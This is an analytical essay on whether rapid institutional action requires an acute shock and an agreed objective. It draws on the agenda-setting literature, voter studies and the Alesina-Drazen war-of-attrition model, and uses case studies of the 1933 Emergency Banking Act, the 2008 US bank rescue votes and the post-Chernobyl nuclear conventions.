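# Whether fast institutional action requires an acute shock and an agreed objective

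## What does the claim say, and what would prove it wrong?

Parliaments, ministries, regulators and international bodies usually respond slowly to a known danger. Years pass between the first expert warning and a law, and a treaty can take longer. Occasionally an institution acts within months. The common explanation is that a disaster came first, such as mass deaths or a market collapse, and after that nobody could dispute the problem or what would count as fixing it. Economists argued over a version of this idea in the 1980s and 1990s when trying to explain why some developing countries overhauled their economic policies and others delayed. The idea has returned in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where experts have warned of severe harm but people disagree about which event would settle the matter and what success would look like.

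In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that the risks in nuclear safety and banking "became governable only once a tangible failure collapsed political resistance". They also write that international regimes have "rarely" emerged from foresight alone. These are different claims, and people writing on this subject often shift from one to the other.

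### The strong form and the weak form

In the strong form of the claim, institutions act fast only when an acute shock produces consensus and a measurable goal. In the weak form, shocks and goals make fast action more likely. If the strong form is true, people who want quick rules against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone are wasting their time, and would do better to draft plans for the aftermath. If only the weak form is true, they are unlikely to succeed but still could.

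Robert Bates and Anne Krueger defended something close to the strong form of the claim in 1993. They wrote that there was "no recorded instance" of a government starting a reform programme while growth was satisfactory and prices and the balance of payments were stable (quoted in Tommasi 2002, *Crisis, Political Institutions, and Policy Reform*).

The strong form also combines two conditions that can occur separately. A country can suffer a shock and then disagree for years about what to do, or it can agree on a numerical target and a deadline without any shock. So a test has to record the shock and the objective separately, and check whether the objective came from the shock or existed before it.

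### What counts as fast, and what counts as a shock

Fast action, or action at crisis speed, means a binding rule in force or a funded programme under way within twelve months of the starting point. Speeches, inquiries and voluntary pledges do not count, nor do statutes that have passed but do not yet bind anyone. Twelve months is a convention that gives a legislature roughly one budget and one session, and another cut-off would be defensible. The cut-off must be the same for every case, so that nobody can stretch it to fit a favourite example. Some cases fail at twelve months but pass at 24 or 36, and those later results matter where they change the verdict.

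Taken literally, the strong form of the claim is false, because every parliament funds something new each year without a disaster to prompt it. The claim is worth testing only where institutions act against a serious danger and the action burdens people with the means to resist. The speed of action is also separate from its quality. Tommasi accepts that crises may have helped governments introduce reforms with good titles, but doubts that they helped governments carry those reforms out well.

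Institutional action can start in three ways. An *acute shock* is a sudden, widely seen event that harms many people or destroys much wealth within days or weeks. An *alarming event* is just as sudden and widely seen but does little or no direct harm; it shows that harm is possible, as a near miss does. In a *forecast-only case*, institutions act on a prediction or a scientific finding, without an acute shock or an alarming event. Harm that accumulates slowly is not an acute shock, however large it is. Smoking kills more people than almost any sudden disaster, but it does so over decades, so a government that acts against it on the strength of epidemiology alone is a forecast-only case.

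An *agreed objective* is a goal that everyone whose consent matters has accepted, with a way to measure whether it has been met and usually a date. "Cut deaths from this disease below a thousand a year by 2030" would qualify if the health ministry, the treasury and the hospitals had all accepted it. "Make the banks safer" would not qualify, because two people could look at the same banks and disagree about whether they had become safer.

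Wars need a separate rule because so many famous crash programmes come from them. A war is an acute shock for a state fighting it and at least an alarming event for a neutral state, so no wartime programme can serve as a forecast-only case, even if a scientist's prediction was the immediate reason for it. The American atomic bomb project grew out of physicists' forecasts, but the heavy spending came after the United States had entered the Second World War, so we cannot tell from it what a forecast does alone. This rule excludes some informative history and favours the strong form of the claim, which seems right when the aim is to find out whether a clean counterexample exists. A long rivalry without fighting, such as the Cold War, is not a shock, but it can loosen budgets, which complicates any case that comes out of it.

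### Two clocks

American drug regulation shows how much the measured speed of institutional action depends on the starting date. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 gave the government no authority to review products before they went on sale. A bill to replace it was introduced in 1933 and, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), languished in Congress for five years. There was ample evidence during that time, including an exhibit of bad products, all legal under the existing law, that a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors".

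In 1937 a Tennessee company marketed Elixir Sulfanilamide, a form of a new sulfa drug meant to appeal to children. Nobody had tested the solvent, a toxic chemical similar to antifreeze. USP, which sets quality standards for American medicines, dates the scandal to that autumn and puts the deaths at 107. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, which required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before marketing it.

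The *event-to-action time*, from the shock to the law, was eight or nine months, which easily passes the twelve-month test. The *warning-to-action time*, from the first credible expert warning to the law, was at least five years if counted from the 1933 bill, and much longer if counted from the flaws that became apparent soon after 1906. Both figures are correct, so the same case can be cited to show that disasters make governments act quickly or that governments ignore experts.

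The shorter figure also leaves out work done before the deaths. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's own magazine, reports that by 1937 the parties had settled most of their disagreements over the replacement bill and that Congress had stalled. The deaths sped up a nearly finished bill, and the public outcry reshaped its drug provisions to prevent another such poisoning. Any estimate of the time the deaths saved is a guess, but Congress would surely have needed longer if it had started from scratch in October 1937.

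A forecast-only case has no event, so the response can only be timed from the first credible warning, which is the slower of the two clocks. This makes comparison with event cases lopsided, because the event clock starts when politicians are most willing to listen, while the warning clock starts when a few specialists know something that hardly anyone else believes. The date of the "first credible warning" is also open to manipulation. Almost any response looks slow when timed from a lone researcher's early paper, but the same response may look prompt when timed from the official assessment that confirmed the paper fifteen years later. A verdict on such a case means little unless it includes the warning, its date and a reason for treating that warning as the credible one.

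### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, because it is often present when nothing is burning. Tommasi notes that writers on economic crisis and reform often leave it unclear whether they mean that crisis is necessary for reform, is sufficient for it, or just makes it easier.

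Under the strong form, a shock is necessary for fast action, so one clear case of fast action without a shock refutes it. The case must meet the twelve-month test, concern a serious danger and have no acute shock anywhere near it. A case that begins with an alarming event also counts against the strong form as worded, but a defender can reply that a bad enough scare is a kind of shock. A defender can't make that reply if institutions acted on a forecast alone.

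Shocks that lead to no action show that a shock is not enough, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for one. They don't disprove the strong form of the claim, which doesn't say that every disaster brings a response.

Counterexamples turned up quickly in the argument over economic reform. Tommasi quotes John Williamson and Stephan Haggard, who concluded in 1994 that crisis is "clearly neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition to initiate reform", though they added that it had often played a critical part. They had found governments that reformed without a crisis, including those of Australia, Colombia and Portugal. These cases refute the claim Bates and Krueger made, but they don't quite refute the claim about speed, because a government can begin a reform in calm conditions and still take many years over it.

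A table of invented numbers shows how the claims fit together. Suppose a period had 100 acute shocks and 1,000 serious dangers that experts warned about but that produced no shock.

| | Fast action | No fast action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute shock | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Warning, no shock | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

In this imaginary world, two thirds of all fast action (10 cases of 15) follows a shock. The strong form is false, because the five cases in the bottom row are fast action without a shock. The weak form is true. Fast action follows 10 per cent of shocks but only 0.5 per cent of mere warnings, so a shock makes it twenty times as likely. Still, nine shocks in ten are not followed by fast action. Someone who knew only the ten cases in the top left corner would see fast action follow a disaster every time, and might well believe the strong form.

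### Judging by famous cases

Political scientists call reading only that corner of the table selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how this can mislead. Scholars had studied five fast-growing countries (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five kept their trade unions under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia the pattern held, and differences in repression accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the wider set of developing countries the figure fell to 7 per cent and the relationship turned slightly negative.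 Many slow-growing countries had repressed their unions too. Geddes added that such a simple test could not prove the theory false.

For the strong form, though, it is right to start from the outcome. Gisselquist (2014), in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, borrows the political scientist Douglas Dion's example of the hypothesis that a state crisis is necessary for a social revolution. A researcher can test it by listing all social revolutions, drawing a random sample, and checking whether a state crisis preceded each one. Starting from a list of state crises would not test it, because the hypothesis does not predict that every crisis ends in revolution. A single revolution without a prior crisis counts against the hypothesis, while even many revolutions preceded by crises only lend it support.

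To test the claim, we would list fast actions and look for any that happened without a shock. The list would have to include all fast actions or a random sample of them. Such a list is hard to compile because disasters attract journalists, inquiries and historians, while a danger that an institution headed off leaves much less of a record and may not look like a danger in retrospect. Any list drawn up from memory will therefore include too many shocks and make the strong form of the claim look better supported than it is. The Chatham House paper chose its three cases from among crises (the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19), so it can help to show whether a crisis is enough for fast action, but not whether institutions need one.

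Testing the weak form takes more work, because it requires collecting cases of both shocks and warnings, with and without action, and comparing how often action followed each. The weak form can also hold even if evidence disproves the strong form. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, made this point about Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, in which foreign military threat starts the process that leads to revolution. Geddes had used the theory as another example of badly chosen cases. Sekhon replied that Geddes's own data supported Skocpol if the threat merely raises the probability of revolution, though he did not rebut her criticism of the research design.

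### When a crisis is whatever came before the action

In 1996 the economist Dani Rodrik objected that the link between crisis and reform has "a strong element of tautology". People discuss reform only when they think current policies are failing, and a crisis is an extreme case of policy failure, so it is hardly surprising that crises come before reforms. He also thought the hypothesis was close to unfalsifiable, because when a country in trouble fails to reform, defenders of the hypothesis can always answer that the trouble was not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, explained the president's lack of support for his fiscal package this way.

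Severity is little help in defining a crisis. Mexico stabilised its economy in 1987–88 from inflation of 159 per cent a year, while Peru did so in 1990 from more than 12,000 per cent. If both levels count as "the crisis that forced reform", the word marks when the government gave way but does not explain why it did so then. Tommasi similarly worries that a common threshold is hard to set because what people regard as a crisis depends on what they had come to expect. Accounts that also accept a "perceived" crisis are even harder to disprove, since any government that acts in a hurry must have perceived some kind of trouble.

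Rodrik's objection is strong against "crisis" in this loose sense. It is much weaker against a sudden event whose deaths or financial losses can be counted, provided the analyst classifies the event by its harm before looking up what the government did. An explosion that kills two hundred people is an acute shock whether or not a law follows. The requirement that the event be widely seen is still partly circular, because people are more likely to remember a disaster that led to a famous law. Press coverage in the first days is therefore a better measure of an event's visibility than its place in textbooks.

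The same mistake is easy to make with objectives. A programme that succeeded tends to look as if it always had a clear goal, because everyone now knows what it achieved. The evidence that counts is a target written down at the start and specific enough that a failure to meet it would have been obvious.

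## Why would a shock make institutions move faster?

A disaster may teach people that a danger exists, but that explains little about cases like the American drug law of 1938, because Congress had known about the old law's flaws for years and already had a replacement bill in front of it. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways a sudden, harmful event could speed up a government that already knows about a problem. The event might push the issue up a crowded agenda, bring in outsiders after years of control by specialists, change what politicians can gain from acting, or make it too politically damaging for opponents to keep blocking a reform. Each of these would support the weak form of the claim. The strong form also requires that only a shock can have this effect.

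### A place on a crowded agenda

A legislature can handle only a few matters at a time, so most known problems wait. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy to find out why some problems get taken up, and explained his answer in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, summarises it as three parallel, largely separate streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people want the government to fix. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists write and revise whether or not anyone asks for them. The politics stream contains elections and public opinion. A *policy window* is a short period in which someone can join a recognised problem to a ready proposal while the politics are favourable. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs,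 and many have promoted the same proposal for years.

A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful event that moves an issue up the agenda and can open such a window. It draws attention partly because the harm is concentrated in one event. Kingdon observed that a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more attention than 200 car accidents. The crash can matter even if officials learn nothing new about aviation, because it moves aviation ahead of the other issues they had planned to discuss.

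Institutions can act quickly after a shock partly because proposals already exist. The United States changed its aviation security rules unusually fast after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change* (Warnement 2015) cites earlier research showing that none of the issues was new. The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 and the loss of TWA flight 800 in 1996 had already led to long debates, so many of the ideas were "on the shelf". The 1938 drug law also followed years of drafting.

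The opportunity for reform after a shock is also temporary. Birkland describes reformers hurrying to attach their proposal to the problem after a focusing event, while opponents try to delay until alarm gives way to arguments about cost. Some of the haste after a disaster is therefore deliberate, because reformers expect to lose if they wait.

Kingdon thought a policy window could open without a disaster, through a change in an indicator such as the unemployment or crime rate. His account gives good reasons to expect faster action after a shock, but it doesn't imply that a shock is necessary.

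### Long stability and sudden bursts

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory to explain why a policy can stay almost unchanged for decades and then change a great deal in a year or two. The name comes from the idea in evolutionary biology that species stay stable for long periods and change in bursts. Most issues are handled by a small circle of specialists, typically a legislative committee, an agency and the affected industry, and many such circles work in parallel. When one circle and its way of seeing the problem dominate, Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly, which usually protects the status quo.

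Congress as a whole and the president, by contrast, take up big issues more or less one at a time. When an issue reaches them, the specialists lose control of it. Birkland reports Baumgartner and Jones's observation that more attention to a public problem usually brings more criticism. That criticism attracts further attention, so the specialists' monopoly can collapse quickly.

In this theory, a shock is one of several possible triggers. A scandal, a court ruling or a well-run campaign can also bring in outsiders. Complaints can build up for years under a policy monopoly, and then a modest event may set off a large change that a much worse event failed to produce ten years earlier. The size of the change is therefore a poor guide to how much the event contributed to it.

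### What voters reward

Politicians who want re-election have little reason to prevent a disaster if voters give them no credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do, using the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For roughly 3,100 counties, they added up federal spending in the three years before each election on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. They then estimated how a county's vote for the president's party varied with that spending, allowing for the county's usual vote, national swings and disaster damage.

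Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, which gained about 0.77 percentage points when relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a head, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $15 depends on the interest and depreciation rates they assumed, and it is an average, so an extra dollar would probably have saved less. Still, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

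Voters seem to have rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, had no measurable effect on votes. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters are indifferent to prevention in particular or to public goods in general.

A disaster mainly increases politicians' incentive to compensate victims. Counties that suffered more damage got more relief but no extra preparedness money. Comparing counties would miss a nationwide rise in preparedness after a famous disaster, which Healy and Malhotra think does happen. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans that August, and California voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control the next year.

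Public concern after a shock may not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent called flood protection their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller.

Studies disagree about whether voters dislike paying for prevention. The French study *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2024) found much the same pattern as Healy and Malhotra. Between 2008 and 2020, prevention plans reduced the damage that disasters did to municipal budgets, but voters did not reward the mayors. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, which measured attitudes directly, found strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Both findings can be right, since people may favour prevention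 when asked about it but not think of it when they vote.

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and whether they would vote for a flood dam. People who had lived through a disaster did not support prevention more than others did, which casts doubt on the idea that shocks work by teaching their victims to want prevention. Telling respondents that prevention was more effective or cheaper did raise support. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, proposes that voters value effective prevention as much as effective relief but doubt that prevention will work, an explanation he tested with an experiment in rural Malawi. If he is right, evidence that a measure works could create some of the support that people expect a disaster to create.

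### Waiting for the other side to pay

Politicians may notice a danger, have a remedy and expect credit for using it, and still not act, because someone has to bear the burden. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, asked why governments let large deficits and inflation continue when everyone can see that the policy has to end. They borrowed a model from biology called the *war of attrition*, in which two animals fight over a prize, fighting hurts both, and the first to quit loses. In their version, two groups agree that taxes must rise, but the group that gives in first will pay the larger share. Each holds out, hoping the other will give in, while inflation hurts them both.

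France after the First World War is one of their main examples. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a levy on capital, so both opposed him. Eighteen months passed without action while inflation rose and capital left the country. Raymond Poincaré's government ended the crisis in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924. Britain also had a large deficit after the war, but the dominant Conservatives quickly closed it on terms that suited their voters.

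In the model, a group gives in when its loss from waiting another moment equals its expected gain. The expected gain is the chance that the rival gives in at that moment, multiplied by the benefit of winning. Each group knows how much inflation hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other. The groups that suffer most give in earliest, so as time passes without a concession, each side learns that its rival is tougher than it had hoped. Without this uncertainty there would be no delay, because the group known to suffer more could not expect to outlast the other and would give in immediately.

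When the status quo suddenly becomes more harmful, reform comes sooner. Groups can still veto a reform, but doing so hurts them more. Anything that cushions them has the opposite effect. For example, Alesina and Drazen argue that indexation should postpone reform because it protects incomes from inflation. They also predict that countries will stabilise sooner if their institutions make it harder for groups to veto a programme. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested predictions of this kind on a large sample of countries. They found that governments were more likely to stabilise during crises, but also when they had just taken office, when one party had a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints.

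Alesina and Drazen were sceptical of explanations that rely on outside shocks, because these do not show why countries fail to reform as soon as the shock arrives, or why many reforms happen without any obvious change in circumstances. In their model, time alone can bring about reform, because costs add up and one side eventually accepts terms it had earlier refused. This fits Poincaré's second attempt and Israel's stabilisation of July 1985, much of which the government had previously rejected.

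### An illustration with numbers

In a simplified version of Alesina and Drazen's model, two identical sides each lose *c* for every month without a reform, and the side that gives in ends up worse off than the winner by *D*. Both sides know each other's costs, which they don't in the original model, but neither can predict exactly when the other will give in.

Consider one side deciding whether to wait a little longer. Waiting costs *c* a month. It pays off if the rival gives in, which happens at some rate per month, and the prize is then *D*. If waiting were clearly worth it, both sides would wait, nobody would ever give in, and waiting would turn out to be worthless. If waiting were clearly not worth it, both would give in immediately, and then either could win the whole of *D* by waiting a moment longer. The only stable rate for both sides is the one at which cost and expected gain are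 equal:

rate of giving in × *D* = *c*, so each side gives in at a rate of *c*/*D* a month.

Either side can end the deadlock, so it ends at a rate of 2*c*/*D* a month, and the average delay is *D*/(2*c*) months. Each side loses *c* a month while waiting, so its average loss is *D*/2.

| | *c* | *D* | Average delay | Average loss to each side while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 12 | 6 months | 6 |
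| Shock raises the cost of waiting | 12 | 12 | half a month | 6 |
| Agreement narrows the gap between winner and loser | 1 | 4 | 2 months | 2 |
| Shock and agreement together | 12 | 4 | about 5 days | 2 |
| Shock doubles the cost of waiting and the gap | 2 | 24 | 6 months | 12 |

A shock, which raises *c*, or an agreement, which lowers *D*, can shorten the delay on its own. In this example the shock shortens it more, but it does not reduce the sides' total loss from the standoff, because they suffer twelve times as much for a twelfth of the time. The agreement reduces both the delay and the loss.

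The last row shows that a shock may not speed up action if it makes the eventual bill larger as well as making delay more painful, because the two effects can cancel out. Something similar happens in Alesina and Drazen's model, where a growing public debt raises the losses from waiting and the gain from winning in the same proportion.

Suppose instead that the pain is intense but lasts only a month, with *c* rising from 1 to 12 and then falling back. The chance that one side gives in during that month is about 86 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent in an ordinary month. If neither does, the expected wait goes back to six months. The month of intense pain is the model's version of a policy window, so a shock that people soon forget may achieve nothing.

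The term *D* also makes the idea of an agreed objective more precise. French politicians in the 1920s agreed that the deficit had to be eliminated, but this did not help them because they disagreed about who should pay. A target with a number and a date lowers *D* only if it comes with an accepted way of sharing the cost, or at least rules out the most unequal ways. Otherwise both sides can accept the target and keep waiting.

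One result in Alesina and Drazen's full model comes close to the strong form of the claim. They write *α* for the loser's share of the new taxes, which lies between a half and one, and *θ* for the welfare a group loses for each unit of tax that the government raises by harmful means such as inflation. If *θ* is smaller than *α* − ½, the group would rather live with the deadlock forever than lose. If all groups are in that position, the deadlock can end only if something outside the contest changes. They suggest that this may be what happened in France in the 1930s, when prices were falling and the deficits remained unresolved until the Second World War. A shock that raises *θ* can end the deadlock, but so can a fairer division of the taxes. If the loser's share falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the threshold for *θ* falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

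### What the model leaves out

Both groups in the model know about the problem and agree that something must be done. Many dangers do not meet those conditions. If most people have never heard of a risk, or think the experts are exaggerating, narrowing *D* will not persuade them to pay, because they are not holding out for better terms. A shock might persuade them by changing what they believe. This effect is separate from *c* and *D*, and is the most important of the three for an unfamiliar danger.

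Alesina and Drazen also take the remedy as given. In their model, higher taxes will close the deficit, and only who pays them is unsettled. When nobody knows what would work, a higher *c* makes everyone more desperate for a solution but doesn't provide one. Kingdon's policy stream accounts for where solutions come from, and the aviation proposals of the 1990s show why that matters.

In the model, the people who can block reform also suffer from the delay, but in practice they often don't. The neighbours of a dangerous chemical plant bear the risk, while its owners may have more influence over the rules. An explosion then speeds up a new law only if it also hurts the owners, for example through lawsuits, lost business or politicians who no longer want to be seen with them. The table above does not cover shocks that hit one side much harder than the other. In Alesina and Drazen's analysis,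 a group that everyone knows is suffering more gives in immediately, so such a shock may produce very fast action on terms that the weaker side would not otherwise have accepted.

People may also not know whether they will win or lose from a reform. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed that this uncertainty can lead voters to reject a reform that would benefit most of them (cited in Fidrmuc and Tichit, 2012, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Crisis*). A pilot scheme or a credible promise of compensation might help, and neither requires a disaster.

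Alesina and Drazen explain when a reform begins, but not whether it lasts. They note that programmes often look successful for a while and then fail. Poincaré's 1924 programme brought only a temporary improvement.

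## What do the strongest cases for the claim show?

Three episodes come closest to what the strong form of the claim predicts. In March 1933 the US Congress passed an emergency banking law on the day it received the bill. In October 2008 it approved a $700 billion bank rescue less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In September 1986 governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. All three episodes followed an acute shock and pass the twelve-month test.

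| | Emergency Banking Act | US bank rescue | Nuclear accident conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | March 1932 | August 2005 | 1984 |
| Shock | 14 February 1933 | 15 September 2008 | 26 April 1986 |
| Rule in force or programme funded | 9 March 1933 | 3 October 2008 | 27 October 1986 and 26 February 1987 |
| Warning-to-action time | 12 months | 3 years | nearly 3 years for the earlier convention |
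| Event-to-action time | 23 days | 18 days | 6 and 10 months |

The warning dates are open to argument. In March 1932 a New Jersey banker, Franklin Fort, told President Herbert Hoover that banks could no longer raise private capital, and proposed a remedy that Congress enacted a year later. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that new financial products might have made a severe crisis more likely. In 1984 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, issued voluntary guidelines on helping a country after a nuclear accident, so its experts had seen the gap by then. The database publisher ProQuest counts 5,504 American banks that shut between 1930 and February 1933, and if the first of those failures is treated as the warning, the time between warning and action was about three years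 instead of one.

### 1933: eighteen days of deadlock, then a law in a day

Dighe, a historian of the bank holiday, writes that most accounts date the panic from 14 February 1933. Michigan's governor closed the state's banks that day because a plan to rescue a Detroit trust company had collapsed. Awalt, who supervised national banks at the time as acting Comptroller of the Currency, describes the negotiations in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (1969). The plan required Henry Ford to let the trust company's other creditors be paid before his own firm, which had $7.5 million on deposit there. Ford refused and threatened to withdraw $25 million from another Detroit bank.

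Depositors in other states then rushed to withdraw their money. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber (2009) finds that currency held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, more than 30 per cent, in the four weeks to 8 March. Hoover's own secretary admitted to him that he had withdrawn money from a Washington bank, according to the National Archives' *Passing of an Era*.

The federal government still took no national action for eighteen days. Hoover had lost the November election, and Franklin Roosevelt would not take office until 4 March. In *Letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, dated 18 February, Hoover (1933) described "a steadily degenerating confidence in the future" and asked his successor for an early statement of policy. Roosevelt made none. By 2 March Hoover was ready to close every bank in the country, but only if Roosevelt promised to call Congress into session to pass emergency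 laws. His attorney general had told him that the legal authority, a wartime statute of 1917, was a "mere shoe string". Roosevelt answered that Hoover had all the power he needed, and refused to take any responsibility before noon on 4 March. Hoover telephoned him twice on the night of 3 March, and *The Banking Crisis* records Roosevelt's reply that the state governors could do as they wished.

The standoff between Hoover and Roosevelt during the 1933 banking panic looks like the war of attrition that Alesina and Drazen described. Both men thought something had to be done, but each wanted the other to take the blame if it failed. Waiting did more damage each day, yet neither gave in. The standoff ended when Roosevelt's inauguration removed Hoover from office. The effect of the shock therefore can't be separated from the effect of a new government with a large majority, and Alesina and colleagues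 found that both speed up reform.

According to Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, New York's leading bankers told the state's governor on about 1 March that they "would rather stay open and take their beating". Two days later, with gold draining out of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, they accepted a statewide bank holiday, provided the record showed that they had not asked for it.

Roosevelt closed all banks at 1 a.m. on 6 March. Three days later his banking bill reached Congress, and the Congressional Record (1933) contains the debate. The House of Representatives allowed forty minutes of debate and no amendments, although the bill had not been printed. The Republican leader, Bertrand Snell, said "the house is burning down" and asked his party to give the president what he wanted. In the Senate, Peter Norbeck said that senators were liable to get themselves "in trouble" by writing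 banking law in an hour. The Senate passed the bill by 73 votes to 7 and Roosevelt signed it at 8:30 that evening, according to the magazine Financial History (2023).

The lopsided vote hid disagreement about the remedy. Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan said he was "utterly out of sympathy" with the theory behind the bill. He wanted banks to reopen with the sound part of their assets under federal insurance, but he voted yes on a formula he "never even saw until 2 hours ago" because the alternative was no help. Senator Huey Long of Louisiana wanted the president to be able to extend the Act's protection to small state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. Senator Duncan Fletcher, who was steering the bill, urged colleagues to leave such matters for later because Roosevelt's closure order expired at midnight. Roosevelt had set that deadline, and he extended the closure two hours after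 signing the Act. A defender could fairly reply that his power to extend it had been doubtful until the Act confirmed it.

Much of the Act's text was written before the panic. Awalt had kept a draft law on reorganising failed banks in a safe for months, and officials copied it in whole as one of the Act's five parts. Another part, which let the government buy shares in banks, came from an idea Fort had in March 1932. He first raised it with the Comptroller at the time, who feared that another law to help banks would alarm the public. In January 1933 Awalt had a bill drafted and put it in the safe with the other. Officials of the outgoing administration then did much of the drafting for the new one. The panic removed the opposition to proposals that specialists had already written, as one would expect from Kingdon's account of policy windows.

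### 2008: one House, two votes, four days apart

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson proposed the rescue in the week after Lehman failed. The House rejected it on Monday 29 September by 228 votes to 205 (Li 2009, a thesis on the votes), and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 777 points that day, about 7 per cent. On Wednesday the Senate passed an amended version. On Friday 3 October the House approved it by 263 to 171 and President George W. Bush signed it that afternoon, according to The Hill's *House reverses course, approves bailout bill*.

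Between Monday's and Friday's House votes on the bailout, 58 members switched from no to yes, 33 Democrats and 25 Republicans. *Bailout vote switchers & House goodbyes*, a post on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, reports that one member switched the other way and one who had missed the first vote took part in the second. These changes account exactly for the difference between the two totals, so everyone else voted the same way both times.

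Of these cases, this one comes closest to a natural experiment. The members, the president and the basic $700 billion plan were the same on both days, and the election was still about a month away. But several things changed besides share prices, which weakens the switch as evidence that a sudden loss can move a legislature.

The Senate had added tax breaks, relief from the alternative minimum tax (a parallel income tax that was catching more and more middle-class families), disaster aid, a rule on insurance cover for mental illness and a higher limit on deposit insurance to the rescue bill. Such additions can win votes without changing the main proposal, because a member who dislikes the rescue may still like the package as a whole. Leaders of both parties also spent the week phoning and meeting reluctant members. The public mood shifted too, and the Washington Times (2008) reported a change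 in the tone of the angry calls flooding congressional offices. Members who switched told the paper that acting at once on an imperfect bill now mattered more than waiting for the right one. Politicians would prefer to give that explanation, so it should be treated with some caution.

Researchers have tried to separate these influences by comparing members. Ramírez, in a working paper for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, found that economic conditions and donations from political action committees (groups that raise money for candidates) help explain both votes. Donations from the American Bankers Association appear to help explain who switched. Miller (2013), in an undergraduate thesis, found that members' ideology, donations and the closeness of their election race were important to how they voted.

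Even with more data, comparing members cannot measure the effect of the market's fall, because all of them saw it on the same afternoon. It can show which members were easier to persuade. Donations differed between members, but a member's ties to bankers were much the same on Monday as on Friday, so those ties may show who was open to persuasion without being what persuaded them.

Twelve members changing sides would have reversed Monday's result, and 58 did, which is weak evidence that the additions to the bill were not the only reason it passed. Leaders had little reason to keep adding provisions to win votes once they had a safe margin. But members may also have joined once they saw that the bill would pass, since a yes vote is less risky in a larger crowd. The most reasonable reading is that the market fall made refusing riskier and the additions made giving in easier. Alesina and Drazen's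 model includes both effects, but here they occurred in the same four days, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Of the 228 House members who voted no on Monday, 170 voted no again on Friday, even though their first vote had set off the sharpest market fall most of them had seen in office. The Chatham House paper says that in the financial crisis emergency powers "bypassed normal veto points". That describes the Federal Reserve's emergency lending well, but not the $700 billion rescue, which the House rejected once and then approved with 39 per cent of those voting still against.

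### Chernobyl and the duty to warn the neighbours

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after pressure from Sweden, where workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant had detected abnormal radiation two days after the explosion. By then, fallout had reached much of Europe. No general treaty obliged a state to tell its neighbours about such a release.

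The governments whose consent mattered quickly announced their support. On 5 May the leaders of the seven large Western economies, meeting in Tokyo, called for a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system of prompt warning in a televised speech. His government's secrecy had just embarrassed it worldwide, which gave him a reason of his own to act. Government experts drafted two conventions in Vienna in about four weeks that summer, and the IAEA's member states adopted them in late September. The Convention on Early Notification came into force on 27 October and the Convention on Assistance the following February.

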